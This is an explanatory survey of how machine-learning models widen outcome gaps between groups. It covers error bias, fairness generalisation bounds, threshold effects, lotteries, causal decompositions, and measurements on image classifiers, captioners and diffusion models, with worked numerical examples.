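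In a study of marking software by Wang and colleagues, the gap shifted by far less than the limit. They trained models to give 0, 1 or 2 points to answers from a California science test, and measured the gap in top marks between English learners and other pupils. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers across the test. On five questions, the models agreed with human markers on 89% to 94% of answers, so dividing the error rate by 0.14 gives limits of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The true limits are lower, because giving an answer 0 points instead of 1 is an error but does not affect top marks. The average shift on each question was between 0.007 and 0.016. All five shifts widened the gap and were statistically significant, but reaching the limit would have required nearly every error to fall on English learners and to go in the same direction. English learners also had few top marks to lose,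 since only 3.76% of their answers had earned one on the median question in the test.

Even a small shift can matter relative to the initial gap. Wang and colleagues calculate that the models widened the gaps in the training data by 3.4% to 9.0%.

### From the training data to new people

The identity and both limits describe people whose labels and predictions are already on record. A bank also needs to know what the model will do with next year's applicants. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a guarantee for new people from the same population as the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ(t):

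|prediction gap in the population| ≤ |label gap in the training data + error bias on the training data| + t

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the theorem limits the size of the gap in either direction. By the identity, the prediction gap on the training data is the sum of the label gap and the error bias. The analyst chooses the margin t, which allows for the difference between the sample and the population. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ(t), and a wider margin makes failure less likely.

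Suppose the label gap is 0.20, the error bias is −0.15 and t is 0.10. The theorem limits the gap among new people to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. With an error bias of +0.15, the limit would be 0.45. If the labels had no gap but the error bias were +0.15, the limit would be 0.25.

When the learning algorithm chooses from a finite number of candidate models, M, the formula for δ(t) is:

δ(t) = 4 × M² × e^(−k × t²), where k = (comparison group's size × protected group's size) / total size

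M appears because having more models to choose from raises the risk of picking one whose gap in the sample differs by chance from its gap in the population. If there are infinitely many candidates, as when a rule has adjustable weights, Zhang and colleagues replace M² with an expression based on the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the candidates could sort into two classes in every possible way. Linear rules with nine features have a VC dimension of 10. To guarantee with 97% probability that such a rule's gap in the population is within 0.1 of its gap in the sample, the theorem requires about 20,000 people in each group.

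The number k is always smaller than the size of the smaller group, so adding people to the larger group soon stops helping. For a million candidate models, the theorem requires 13,000 people if the protected group makes up half the sample, but about 69,000 if it makes up 5%.

These numbers are sufficient, but a model may generalise well with far less data. The theorem is of little use for large neural networks, so later researchers have tried to replace the count of possible models with a measure of how much the chosen model depends on its data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) begin by showing that the problem arises in practice. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data about reoffending and compared the gap between men and women on the training data with the gap on new data. The two gaps differed noticeably, especially in small samples.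 Some training methods designed to reduce the gap between men and women made this difference larger, in certain cases twice as large as under ordinary training.

The bound from Laakom and colleagues depends on how much information the model carries about the people in the training data. For a given sample size, it is tightest when the groups are the same size, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Laakom and colleagues find it intriguing that the bound does not include labels. Labels are absent because a prediction gap depends only on predictions and group membership, so an auditor can estimate it for new applicants before anyone knows their outcomes. Splitting the gap into a label gap and an error bias does require labels.

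Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, generalise an earlier bound that has a separate margin for each group. It applies to a model that picks a rule at random for each decision, with probabilities that training has adjusted. For a group of m people, the margin is:

√[(KL + ln(4√m / δ)) / (2m)]

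Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and KL measures how far training has moved the probabilities from those fixed before anyone saw the data. Even when KL is 0, a δ of 5% gives a margin of 0.06 for a group of 950 people and 0.25 for a group of 50. The smaller group is 5% of the people but then accounts for nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty about the gap.

Bastian and colleagues also derive a tighter bound and extend it to models that always give the same answer to the same person. Because they can calculate the bound from the training data, they include it in the training objective. The algorithm then lowers the guaranteed limits on the error and the gap together, and the finished model comes with both limits.

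## Why can the best possible classifier widen the gap?

Even a model with no flaws in its design or training can widen the gap, because the available features rarely determine the outcome. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) report that for 95% of the people in a standard set of US census records, the set includes both high earners and low earners with the same features, so some errors are unavoidable.

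The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the fewest errors that the features allow. If 60% of the people with certain features have label 1, predicting 1 for all of them is wrong 40% of the time, and predicting 0 is wrong 60% of the time. The classifier therefore predicts 1 wherever more than half the people have label 1 and 0 wherever fewer than half do, so a 60% chance and a 40% chance of label 1 become predictions of 1 and 0.

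### From 0.08 to 0.40

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a programming course, and the college wants to accept those who will finish it. It knows only whether each applicant has programmed before. Among both men and women, 60% of those with experience would finish, and 40% of those without it would. But 70 of the men have experience, while only 30 of the women do.

| | Men | Women |
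|---|---|---|
| Would finish, with experience | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 |
| Would finish, without experience | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| Would finish, all (label 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Accepted by the best rule | 70 | 30 |
| False positives | 28 | 12 |
| False negatives | 12 | 28 |
| False positives minus false negatives | 16 | −16 |

The label gap is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. The best rule accepts everyone with experience and nobody else, so the prediction gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The error-bias identity of Zhang and colleagues gives the same result, because the error bias is 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32, and 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40.

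The rule accepts 78% of the men who would finish but only 39% of the women who would, even though nothing in this example is prejudiced or badly measured. The applicants' sex is not an input to the rule. The rule is wrong about 40 men and 40 women, so comparing error rates would not reveal the gap.

The gap grows fivefold because experience only weakly predicts finishing. The label gap is the difference in experience between the sexes (0.4) multiplied by the difference that experience makes to the finishing rate (0.2). The threshold replaces the 0.2 with 1. If the finishing rates were 90% and 10%, the gap would grow only from 0.32 to 0.40. If they were 51% and 49%, it would grow fiftyfold, from 0.008 to 0.40. If experience fully determined who finished, the gap would not change.

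### Moving the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is best only if both kinds of error cost the same. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that, for scores calibrated within each group, the cheapest threshold is the same for every group:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If accepting someone who drops out costs the college twice as much as rejecting someone who would have finished, the best threshold is 2/3.

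With experience as the only feature, any threshold from 0.4 up to 0.6 gives a gap of 0.40. A lower threshold accepts everyone and a higher one accepts nobody, so the gap is 0 in both cases.

With more features, the classifier's gap can take more values. Suppose the college adds an entrance test that half the applicants pass, regardless of sex or experience. Among experienced applicants, 80% of those who pass the test would finish the course, as would 40% of those who fail it. Among inexperienced applicants, the figures are 60% and 20%. The applicants are the same people as before, so the label gap is still 0.08.

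| Threshold | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 65 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the best rule accepts exactly the applicants who passed the test, and the gap disappears. At 2/3, the best threshold if dropouts are twice as costly, the gap is 0.20. So a change in costs alone can make the best classifier widen the gap. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) points out that organisations often choose the threshold only after training. The choice may depend on how many suspected frauds investigators have time to examine, or on which customers are worth the price of a retention offer.

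The overall label rates matter too. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) calculates how often the best classifier predicts each label when the features follow bell curves. The weaker the features, the more the classifier favours the more common label. If 75% of people have label 1 and the average features for the two labels are half a standard deviation apart, it predicts label 1 for about 99% of people. The paper calls this excess over the true rate unavoidable, because any correction lowers accuracy. On four real data sets that roughly fitted the paper's assumptions, the excess ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. It was largest for data on drug use, which had the weakest features and the most imbalanced labels.

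Their formula describes a whole population, but it also applies to each of two groups if the classifier knows each person's group. With features as weak as in the 75% example, label rates of 60% and 40% become prediction rates of about 80% and 20%, so the gap triples. Label rates of 90% and 70% become roughly 100% and 96%, so the gap nearly vanishes. The threshold widens the gap when the groups' label rates lie on opposite sides of 50%, and can narrow it when both lie on the same side.

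### Letting chance decide

The college could instead accept each applicant with a probability equal to their score. With experience as the only feature, applicants who have it would have a 60% chance and the rest would have a 40% chance. On average, the college would accept 54 men and 46 women, which keeps the gap at 0.08.

This reduces accuracy. For an applicant whose probability of finishing is p, the chance that the college accepts them and they would drop out is p × (1 − p), and the chance that it rejects them and they would finish is (1 − p) × p. The error rate is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for both kinds of applicant, compared with 40% overall for the threshold. The gap is also 0.08 only on average. With 100 applicants of each sex, its standard deviation is about 0.07, and the college would accept more women than men in roughly one year in nine.

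A lottery also treats identical people differently. Of the 70 men with experience, about 42 would get in and 28 would not, and only luck would separate them. Jain and colleagues defend this when something is scarce. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who argued that a slightly stronger claim should not completely override a slightly weaker one. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing the likelier survivor leaves the other with no chance of getting it. A threshold also repeats the same mistakes, because this college and any other that uses the same rule would always reject the 28 women without experience who would have finished the course.

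The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can produce a grossly unfair winner. Jain and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in which two patients have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. They respond by proposing a lottery only among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, assuming there was enough help for a quarter of the people. Half the places went to those with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed for a year, and a lottery among people near the cut-off filled the rest. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell by only 0.8%. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant separately.

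*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) uses an axiom to argue for chance in ranking. If A is at least as deserving as B with a given probability, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. An employer should therefore not always rank an applicant with a grade average of 3.9 above one with 3.8. The paper also shows that mixing the usual ranking with a random one is not the best compromise, and gives an algorithm that serves the employer better at the same degree of fairness.

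*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a large set of voter records for which a company estimated the probability that each voter belongs to each racial group, then recorded the most likely group. Race is the label here, so the study measures skewed totals rather than a gap between groups, but the same rounding contributes to the skew. In North Carolina, where voters state their own race, the company's labels counted 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the voters' own answers did. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and choosing the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9.

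| Rule for choosing the label | Accuracy | Skew added by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 84.4% | Yes |
| Random draw from the probabilities | 77.6% | None on average |
| Matching | 84.1% | None |

The matching rule assigns all the labels together, as accurately as possible, while keeping each group's total equal to the sum of its probabilities. Dong and colleagues prove that for calibrated scores, the skew from choosing the likeliest group cannot exceed the scores' average error. Better predictions therefore lower this limit, but only perfect ones guarantee no skew.

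### What the threshold adds

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme hiring example. A company has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants, and its model uses only the applicant's sex. The rule with the fewest errors is to hire every man and no woman, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 0.02 to 1.

To measure the threshold's contribution, they define the margin complement, which is a person's yes-or-no prediction minus their score:

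margin complement = (1 if score ≥ threshold, otherwise 0) − score

It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Every prediction is the sum of the score and the margin complement, so the same is true of the averages in each group and of the gaps between them:

prediction gap = gap in average scores + gap in average margin complements

For the company this is 1 = 0.02 + 0.98, and for the college before the entrance test it is 0.40 = 0.08 + 0.32. The 0.32 is also the error bias. The second term equals the error bias whenever average scores match label rates in both groups, as they do for the best possible score. Otherwise, the error bias also includes the score's own contribution, and Plecko and Bareinboim add a separate term for it.

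They then divide both parts by causal route. A direct effect runs straight from group membership to the outcome, as when an employer prefers men to equally qualified women. An indirect effect runs through something that group membership influences, such as education. A spurious effect, in their terms, comes from characteristics that are correlated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age.

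The threshold can act differently on each route. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women have a PhD, and the chance of being hired is 0.1, plus 0.1 for men, plus 0.6 for anyone with a PhD. The label gap is 0.22, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.12 comes from the PhD. A threshold of 0.5 selects everyone with a PhD and nobody else:

| Route | Label gap | Prediction gap, PhD or none | Prediction gap, continuous qualification |
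|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Through the qualification | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

In the PhD version, the threshold removes the direct effect and enlarges the indirect one, but the total hardly changes. According to Plecko and Bareinboim's formula for an example of this kind, the threshold enlarges both effects. The formula is wrong for a PhD, which people either have or lack, but correct for a qualification that varies continuously, as in the last column, where women's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and men's from 0.2 to 1.2.

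Plecko and Bareinboim's main theorem is that group membership affects the best possible score exactly as much as it affects the outcome, along each route. Any further difference in the predictions must come from the threshold. The theorem requires the analyst to know which variables group membership influences, and it assumes there are no unrecorded causes that would confuse the routes. Plecko and Bareinboim acknowledge that these assumptions may limit the method. The simple sum of two gaps needs no causal assumptions.

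The purpose of the division is to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. Under US law, an employer may be able to defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim propose three possible rulings on each causal route:

- If the route has no justification, neither the score nor the threshold may produce a difference along it.
- Under "weak" necessity, the score may reflect the difference in outcomes, but the threshold may add nothing.
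- Under "strong" necessity, the threshold may also add to the difference.

Someone who accepts that experienced programmers deserve higher scores has therefore not yet accepted a gap of 0.40.

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to real records with imagined decision-makers. In US census data, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and an imagined government department gave a bonus to everyone with a probability above 50%. Sex had a direct effect on actual earnings that favoured men, and the threshold added to it. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, race had no statistically significant direct effect on actual reoffending, but it did have one on the score, and the threshold again added to it.

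### Equal scores, unequal decisions

Later research has found that this mismatch between scores and decisions also undermines methods for making models fairer. Training adjusts a model in small steps, which usually don't change its yes-or-no predictions, so some methods reduce the gap between groups' average scores rather than the gap between their decision rates. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) does this, but warns that groups with equal average scores can still have unequal decision rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in decision rates can be close to 1 when the gap in average scores is close to 0. Its method replaces the abrupt threshold with a steep, smooth curve during training, so that the people closest to the threshold have the most influence.

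Scores near the threshold also make the gap hard to estimate. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) gives a method for calculating confidence intervals for gaps in decisions, but it works only if errors in the scores change few decisions. The company in Plecko and Bareinboim's example is far from meeting that condition. If it estimated the men's 51% hiring rate from 1,000 records, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the estimate fell below 50%, and the company would then hire no men either.

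### Is a wider gap the price of accuracy?

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue for accepting the gap. They studied decisions about which defendants to release before trial and showed that using a single risk threshold for everyone best protects public safety. It also holds all defendants to the same standard, whatever their race. Several proposed definitions of fairness would require different thresholds for different races.

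The college example supports the claim about accuracy. If the college knows only the applicants' experience, every rule that ignores sex, including any lottery, satisfies this equation:

error rate = 0.5 − prediction gap / 4

Reducing the gap from 0.40 to 0.08 therefore raises the error rate from 40% to 48%. If the college took sex into account, it could reach the same gap with an error rate of 43.2% by accepting 54 of the 70 experienced men, all 30 experienced women and 16 women without experience. But it would then reject 16 men with experience while accepting 16 women without it. Plecko and Bareinboim show that separate thresholds for each group add a direct effect of group membership, the kind of effect they interpret US disparate treatment law as forbidding.

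How much accuracy the wider gap adds varies widely, however. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, with equal numbers of men and women, the company would be wrong about 49% of applicants if it hired every man and no woman, and about 50% if it hired everyone. The largest possible gap therefore adds one percentage point of accuracy. The trade-off also applies only to the features in use. Once the college can use the entrance test, its most accurate rule has an error rate of 30% and no gap, so the earlier gap of 0.40 arose because the college knew too little about the applicants.

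A single threshold is also only one way to apply "the same standard". With the entrance test and a threshold of 0.5, 74% of the accepted men would finish the course but only 66% of the accepted women, because a larger share of the accepted men score 0.8. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) looks for the most accurate decisions without such a difference. In the COMPAS data, which has 10 risk levels, the solution for Black defendants is a cut-off at level 5. For white defendants, no cut-off gives the exact solution, and the nearest is at level 6.

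Accuracy is not a complete defence under US law. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) says that companies in credit, housing or employment cases typically argue that their model is as accurate as possible, that the business needs this accuracy, and that the disparity is unavoidable. Even if a court accepts that the accuracy is necessary, the company can lose if the plaintiff identifies another system that meets the business's needs with a smaller disparity.

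## Does an easily detected group make amplification worse?

The college's classifier had no access to the applicants' sex, but a person's gender is usually visible in a photograph, so a model that classifies photographs can use it even if nobody lists it as a feature. Researchers first measured amplification in image recognition, and later image experiments varied how easily a model could tell the groups apart.

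### The cooking images

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used two collections of labelled photographs. The researchers kept 212 activities and about 60,000 images from imSitu, which labels what is happening in each picture and who is doing it. They also took 66 kinds of object from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and read each person's gender from the captions. Their model predicts gender together with the activity or objects, so evidence for one affects the prediction of the other.

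For each activity, the study measured men's share of the people performing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking. The model identified the cook as a man in only 16% of the new images it labelled as cooking. Women's lead over men therefore doubled, from 34 to 68 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues defined amplification as the rise in the majority gender's share from the training labels to the predictions. For cooking, that share rose from 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17. Amplification averaged 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, rising to 0.072 and 0.081 where one gender had at least 70% of the training images. It varied a lot between activities. Men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, but fewer than half of all activities showed any amplification.

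These figures describe the share of women among the cooks, whereas a prediction gap would compare how often the model finds cooking in images of women and in images of men. That share can rise even if the model recognises cooking perfectly, because the model may mistake male cooks for women.

### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated mistakes about the task from mistakes about gender. For each group and task, such as women and cooking, they calculate a change:

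change = P(model predicts the task | group) − P(label shows the task | group)

Their score is the average change over all groups and tasks, after reversing the sign wherever the group and the task occur together no more often than chance would predict. With two groups and a task that is more common in the comparison group, this gives:

score = ½ × (change in the comparison group − change in the protected group) = ½ × (prediction gap − label gap)

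The score is therefore half the error bias. If the task is more common in the protected group, the signs flip, so a positive score still means that the existing gap widened. A second score, for mistakes about gender, compares the predicted and actual shares of each gender among images with the same task label.

The 2017 measure could get the direction wrong when the groups differed in size. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of the 90 people in one group and 20 of the 30 in the other have the task label. The smaller group is twice as likely to have the label, but 60% of the people with the label are in the larger group, so the 2017 measure links the task to the larger group. If a model predicts the task for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, the gap grows from 1/3 to 1. The 2017 measure gives −0.6, a large reduction, while the new score is 0.33. The older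 measure also counted only positive associations, so it could miss a model that strengthened a negative association between a group and a task.

The direction of amplification matters, as in the case of keyboards in MS-COCO. Men appeared in 70% of the images labelled with a keyboard and in 83% of those where the model predicted one. The model was exaggerating the number of men near keyboards, guessing "man" for 78% of the images that actually contained one. It did not exaggerate how often keyboards appeared with men, finding them in only 0.20% of the images of men, compared with 0.32% in the labels.

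The model also guessed "man" too often overall, for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for gender until the two figures matched, and the average amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification only lowered it to 0.021. Most of the original finding for objects therefore depended on a badly placed threshold.

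Wang and Russakovsky then trained new models on MS-COCO images in which they partly or completely masked the people:

| Measure | Original images | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gender affects the predicted object | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Object affects the predicted gender | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

Masking people made gender harder to detect, and the score in the second row, which tracks the prediction gap, fell from about zero to slightly negative. This is weak evidence that an easily detected group makes amplification worse, because the changes are tiny and a mask may also hide objects, which adds other kinds of errors.

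### Groups made by inverting images

Researchers cannot easily control how visible gender is in ordinary photographs, or how strongly it is associated with an activity. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues therefore made artificial groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative. They used Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories. They randomly chose half the categories to be the positive class and trained neural networks to predict whether an image belonged to it.

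They inverted positive images with probability ½ − ε and negative images with probability ½ + ε. The label gap between ordinary and inverted images is then 2ε. With ε = 0.3, for example, 80% of ordinary images and 20% of inverted ones are positive, a gap of 0.6. The two groups are equal in size, and inversion is related to the category only through this deliberate correlation. Inversion is also very easy to detect. In preliminary tests, a network recognised it in 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

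Wang and Russakovsky found that equally accurate models can differ a lot in amplification from one training run to the next. Hall and colleagues therefore averaged most results over 20 random assignments of categories to the two classes. They measured amplification with the directional score, using test images with the same bias as the training images.

Networks consistently amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε, and amplification generally increased with ε until the bias was close to its maximum. Amplification was zero at ε = 0, where there was no bias to amplify. At ε = ½, the label gap is already 1, so errors can only reduce it. Amplification there was zero on Fashion MNIST. It was negative on CIFAR-100, probably because the networks sometimes failed to recognise an inverted image.

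Hall and colleagues also tested the effect of a network's capacity by varying the number of layers from 8 to 110, the number of channels in the first layer from 4 to 64, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at a middle setting and rose on either side. They suggest that a small network can extract only easy features, such as inversion, while a large one can extract all the features and uses inversion to become more confident. Accuracy was highest with a penalty of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest with a penalty of 0.00052, so tuning a model for accuracy does not necessarily minimise amplification.

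Training set size had the opposite pattern. Amplification rose and then fell as the training set grew, while accuracy rose steadily. Hall and colleagues think that networks trained on very little data fit accidental patterns and fail to learn the real correlation with inversion.

They also tested whether overconfidence is related to amplification. A network is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The relation was too weak for an auditor to use one to estimate the other. Overconfidence rose throughout, both as they increased capacity and as they reduced the training data. Amplification fell and then rose as capacity increased, but rose and then fell as the training data shrank.

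### The easiest signal first

The clearest evidence about ease of detection comes from following the networks during training. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3, amplification was much stronger early in training and declined as accuracy improved, though it rose slightly whenever Hall and colleagues reduced the size of the training steps. The networks very quickly became accurate on images whose class matched the majority of their group, such as ordinary positive images. Accuracy on the other images started very low and improved slowly.

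An invented set of 100 ordinary and 100 inverted images with the same bias shows how this affects the gap:

| | Ordinary images called positive | Inverted images called positive | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 80 | 20 | 0.60 | |
| Model uses inversion only | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Model uses the object only | 74 | 26 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Model uses both | 81 | 19 | 0.62 | 91% |

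Inversion alone predicts the right class for 80% of the images, so relying on it is the quickest way to reduce errors early in training. But it is wrong for every image that does not match its group, and the gap grows to 1. The model that uses only the object is right 90% of the time for both classes in both groups, and these equal error rates shrink the gap. The last model is right for about 95% of the images that match their group and 75% of the others. Keeping some of the group signal makes it slightly more accurate, and its gap is slightly larger than that of the labels.

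Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the group and the class. The networks now had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the object's category determined the image's group. Early in training, the networks dampened the bias instead of amplifying it, but most of the dampening disappeared later. The data set, the type of network and the strength of the bias were the same as before, so the reversal is good evidence that it matters how hard the group is to recognize relative to the class.

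In a final experiment, they blended two photographs from CIFAR-10, a related set with 10 categories. One photograph determined the group and the other the class:

blended image = η × group image + (1 − η) × class image

The group is easier to see when η is larger. The networks dampened the bias when η was small. The score began to climb once η passed 0.5, where the two photographs are equally visible, and became positive at higher values of η.

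The error-bias identity explains both ends of this range. At η = 0, the group photograph is invisible, so a network makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, and the gap shrinks. At η = 1, only the group photograph is visible. With ε = 0.3, the most accurate rule then predicts the positive class for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, an extreme case of the threshold effect. This raises the gap from 0.6 to 1, which gives a directional score of 0.2.

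*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a formula for when a model relies on the wrong signal first. In its simplest case, each example has two numbers. One has size c and the same sign as the label, which is +1 or −1. The other has size s and the sign of an attribute, such as group membership, that matches the label with probability α. The condition is:

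s × (2α − 1) > c

If training starts with both weights at zero, each weight initially grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. This average is c for the real signal and s × (2α − 1) for the attribute, so the condition holds when the attribute's weight grows faster. With α = 0.8, which corresponds to ε = 0.3, the attribute must be at least 1.67 times as strong as the real signal. If both labels and both groups are equally common, 2α − 1 is the label gap. A larger gap therefore makes the condition easier to meet, which fits the results of Hall and colleagues.

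The paper tested the condition by training a linear model on artificial data. The model's peak loss on examples whose attribute did not match the label changed where the formula predicted. However, the real signal in these data determines every label, so a model trained for long enough makes no errors. The formula therefore explains amplification early in training better than amplification that remains at the end.

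### Many weak clues

In a real photograph, dozens of faint clues, such as clothing, hair and background, may indicate a person's group. Leino and colleagues had already studied how models combine weak evidence. They measured how much more often a model predicts a class than the class occurs. This measure does not involve groups, but calculating it separately for two groups and subtracting one result from the other gives the error bias.

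They generated data in which each class was equally common and had one strong feature pointing towards it. They then added many weak features, all pointing towards class 1. The best classifier predicts each class half the time. If a weak feature has ten times the variance of a strong one, this classifier gives it a tenth of the weight. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, gave the weak features too much weight. Together, they could outweigh the strong feature for class 0, so the model predicted class 1 too often.

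The excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data. Other methods of fitting similar linear models produced less of it, in some cases very little, so the data alone did not cause it.

Leino and colleagues found a similar problem in a neural network that predicted whether human raters had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive". The two labels were almost equally common, but the network predicted one of them 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing the influence of weak features in its last layer reduced the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On prostate cancer data, the same method reduced the excess from 47.3 to 10.0 points and raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. These excesses were therefore largely avoidable, unlike those the best possible classifier produces.

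If one group has more of the weak features that predict a favourable label, the same mistake would raise that group's predictions more and change the gap between groups. Leino and colleagues did not test this.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) proves that, in a form of regression, amplification can also occur when the groups are the same size. But it defines amplification in terms of the groups' test errors, so the result does not directly concern the prediction gap.

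### Newer image models

Later work on photographs has found much less amplification than the cooking example suggests. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) trained nine image models, including vision transformers (a newer type of network), on imSitu. All nine slightly reduced the bias on Wang and Russakovsky's score for the effect of gender on the predicted activity, with scores between −0.0005 and −0.0017. These scores may not be negligible, because an average over 205 activities is bound to be small when a typical activity accounts for only about 0.5% of the images.

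Tokas and colleagues propose a different measure. They train a second model to guess the activity from the person's gender, first using the labels and then using the image model's predictions, and compare how well it does in each case. Before the comparison, they randomly change some labels so that the labels are as inaccurate as the predictions. On this measure, five of the nine models reduced the bias and four amplified it.

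The disagreement arises partly because the two measures use different baselines. Suppose the label gap is 0.6, both labels are equally common and a model is right 70% of the time. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels, the same share as the model's errors, reduces the gap to 0.24. A prediction gap of 0.4 is smaller than the gap in the original labels but larger than the gap in the flipped ones. Someone who wants to know how applicants will fare needs the comparison with the original labels. Comparing with the flipped labels helps to show whether the model's errors are more biased than random mistakes would be.

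The directional score also can't detect amplification when every activity has equal numbers of men and women, because it is then always 0. Tokas and colleagues used their own measure on such a balanced set and found positive scores for all nine models, although most were very small. They argue that unlabelled objects can still reveal gender. For example, if the women in cooking pictures wear hairnets and the men do not, a model can link hairnets, cooking and women even when the labels are balanced.

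In a study of schoolwork, Wang and colleagues found that a language model's internal representation of a science answer contained information about whether the pupil was an English learner, even among answers with the same mark. Given one answer from each group, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 80% of the time. This may help explain why the marking models widened the gap, but top-scoring English learners were also very rare in the training data. The study did not vary how recognisable English learners' writing was, so it cannot separate the two possible causes.

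### Image captions

A captioning model describes both people and objects, so it can exaggerate how often certain objects appear with women and how often women appear with certain objects. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, compared captions from 13 models with human-written MS-COCO captions. To measure the effect of gender on objects, they hid the gender words and trained a second model to guess the person's gender from the rest of the sentence. For the reverse effect, they hid the object words.

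All 13 models had a weaker link from gender to objects than the human captions did, but eight had a stronger link from objects to gender. All eight were among the ten models trained on MS-COCO captions, the only ones whose scores measure amplification of that data. This pattern matches what Wang and Russakovsky found for keyboards, where the main problem was the guess about the person.

The decreases are less certain. The score multiplies the second model's accuracy by how often the captions mention an object. If a captioning model mentioned objects half as often as people do, and the second model were equally accurate on both sets of captions, the score would be (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1) = −0.33. A decrease could therefore occur because the captions mention objects less often, even if they are no less biased.

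Nair and colleagues also masked the people in the pictures they gave to BLIP, one of the 13 models. As the masks grew, the score for the effect of objects on gender rose from 0.10 to 0.33, and the score for race rose from 0.16 to 0.31. BLIP relied more on the surroundings when the person was harder to see. This is the same mechanism as in the inverted images, but here the model predicts the group, so hiding the person makes amplification worse.

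Correcting bias in one direction can affect bias in the other. Equalizer, a method designed to improve the gender words in captions, slightly lowered the score for the effect of objects on gender, from 0.27 to 0.26, but raised the score for the effect of gender on objects from −0.44 to −0.09. The second score was still below zero, so the captions remained less biased in that direction than the human ones.

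### Image generators

Generative models also amplify only some differences. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested ten models on three data sets and found amplification in 15% to 44% of the effects it measured.

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A small model roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data, while deeper ones tended to exaggerate them. The paper attributes this to the deeper models' more abstract internal representations, not to their number of parameters. The result partly resembles what Hall and colleagues found in classifiers, where high-capacity networks amplified more, but so did very small ones.

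*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) links amplification to guidance, a setting that users turn up to make images match a prompt more closely. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, the proportions of colours were within about two percentage points of the training data with guidance off, and moved further from the training data as guidance increased. The same diffusion model amplified in opposite directions when guided by classifiers with opposite biases.

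## What happens when one group has few examples?

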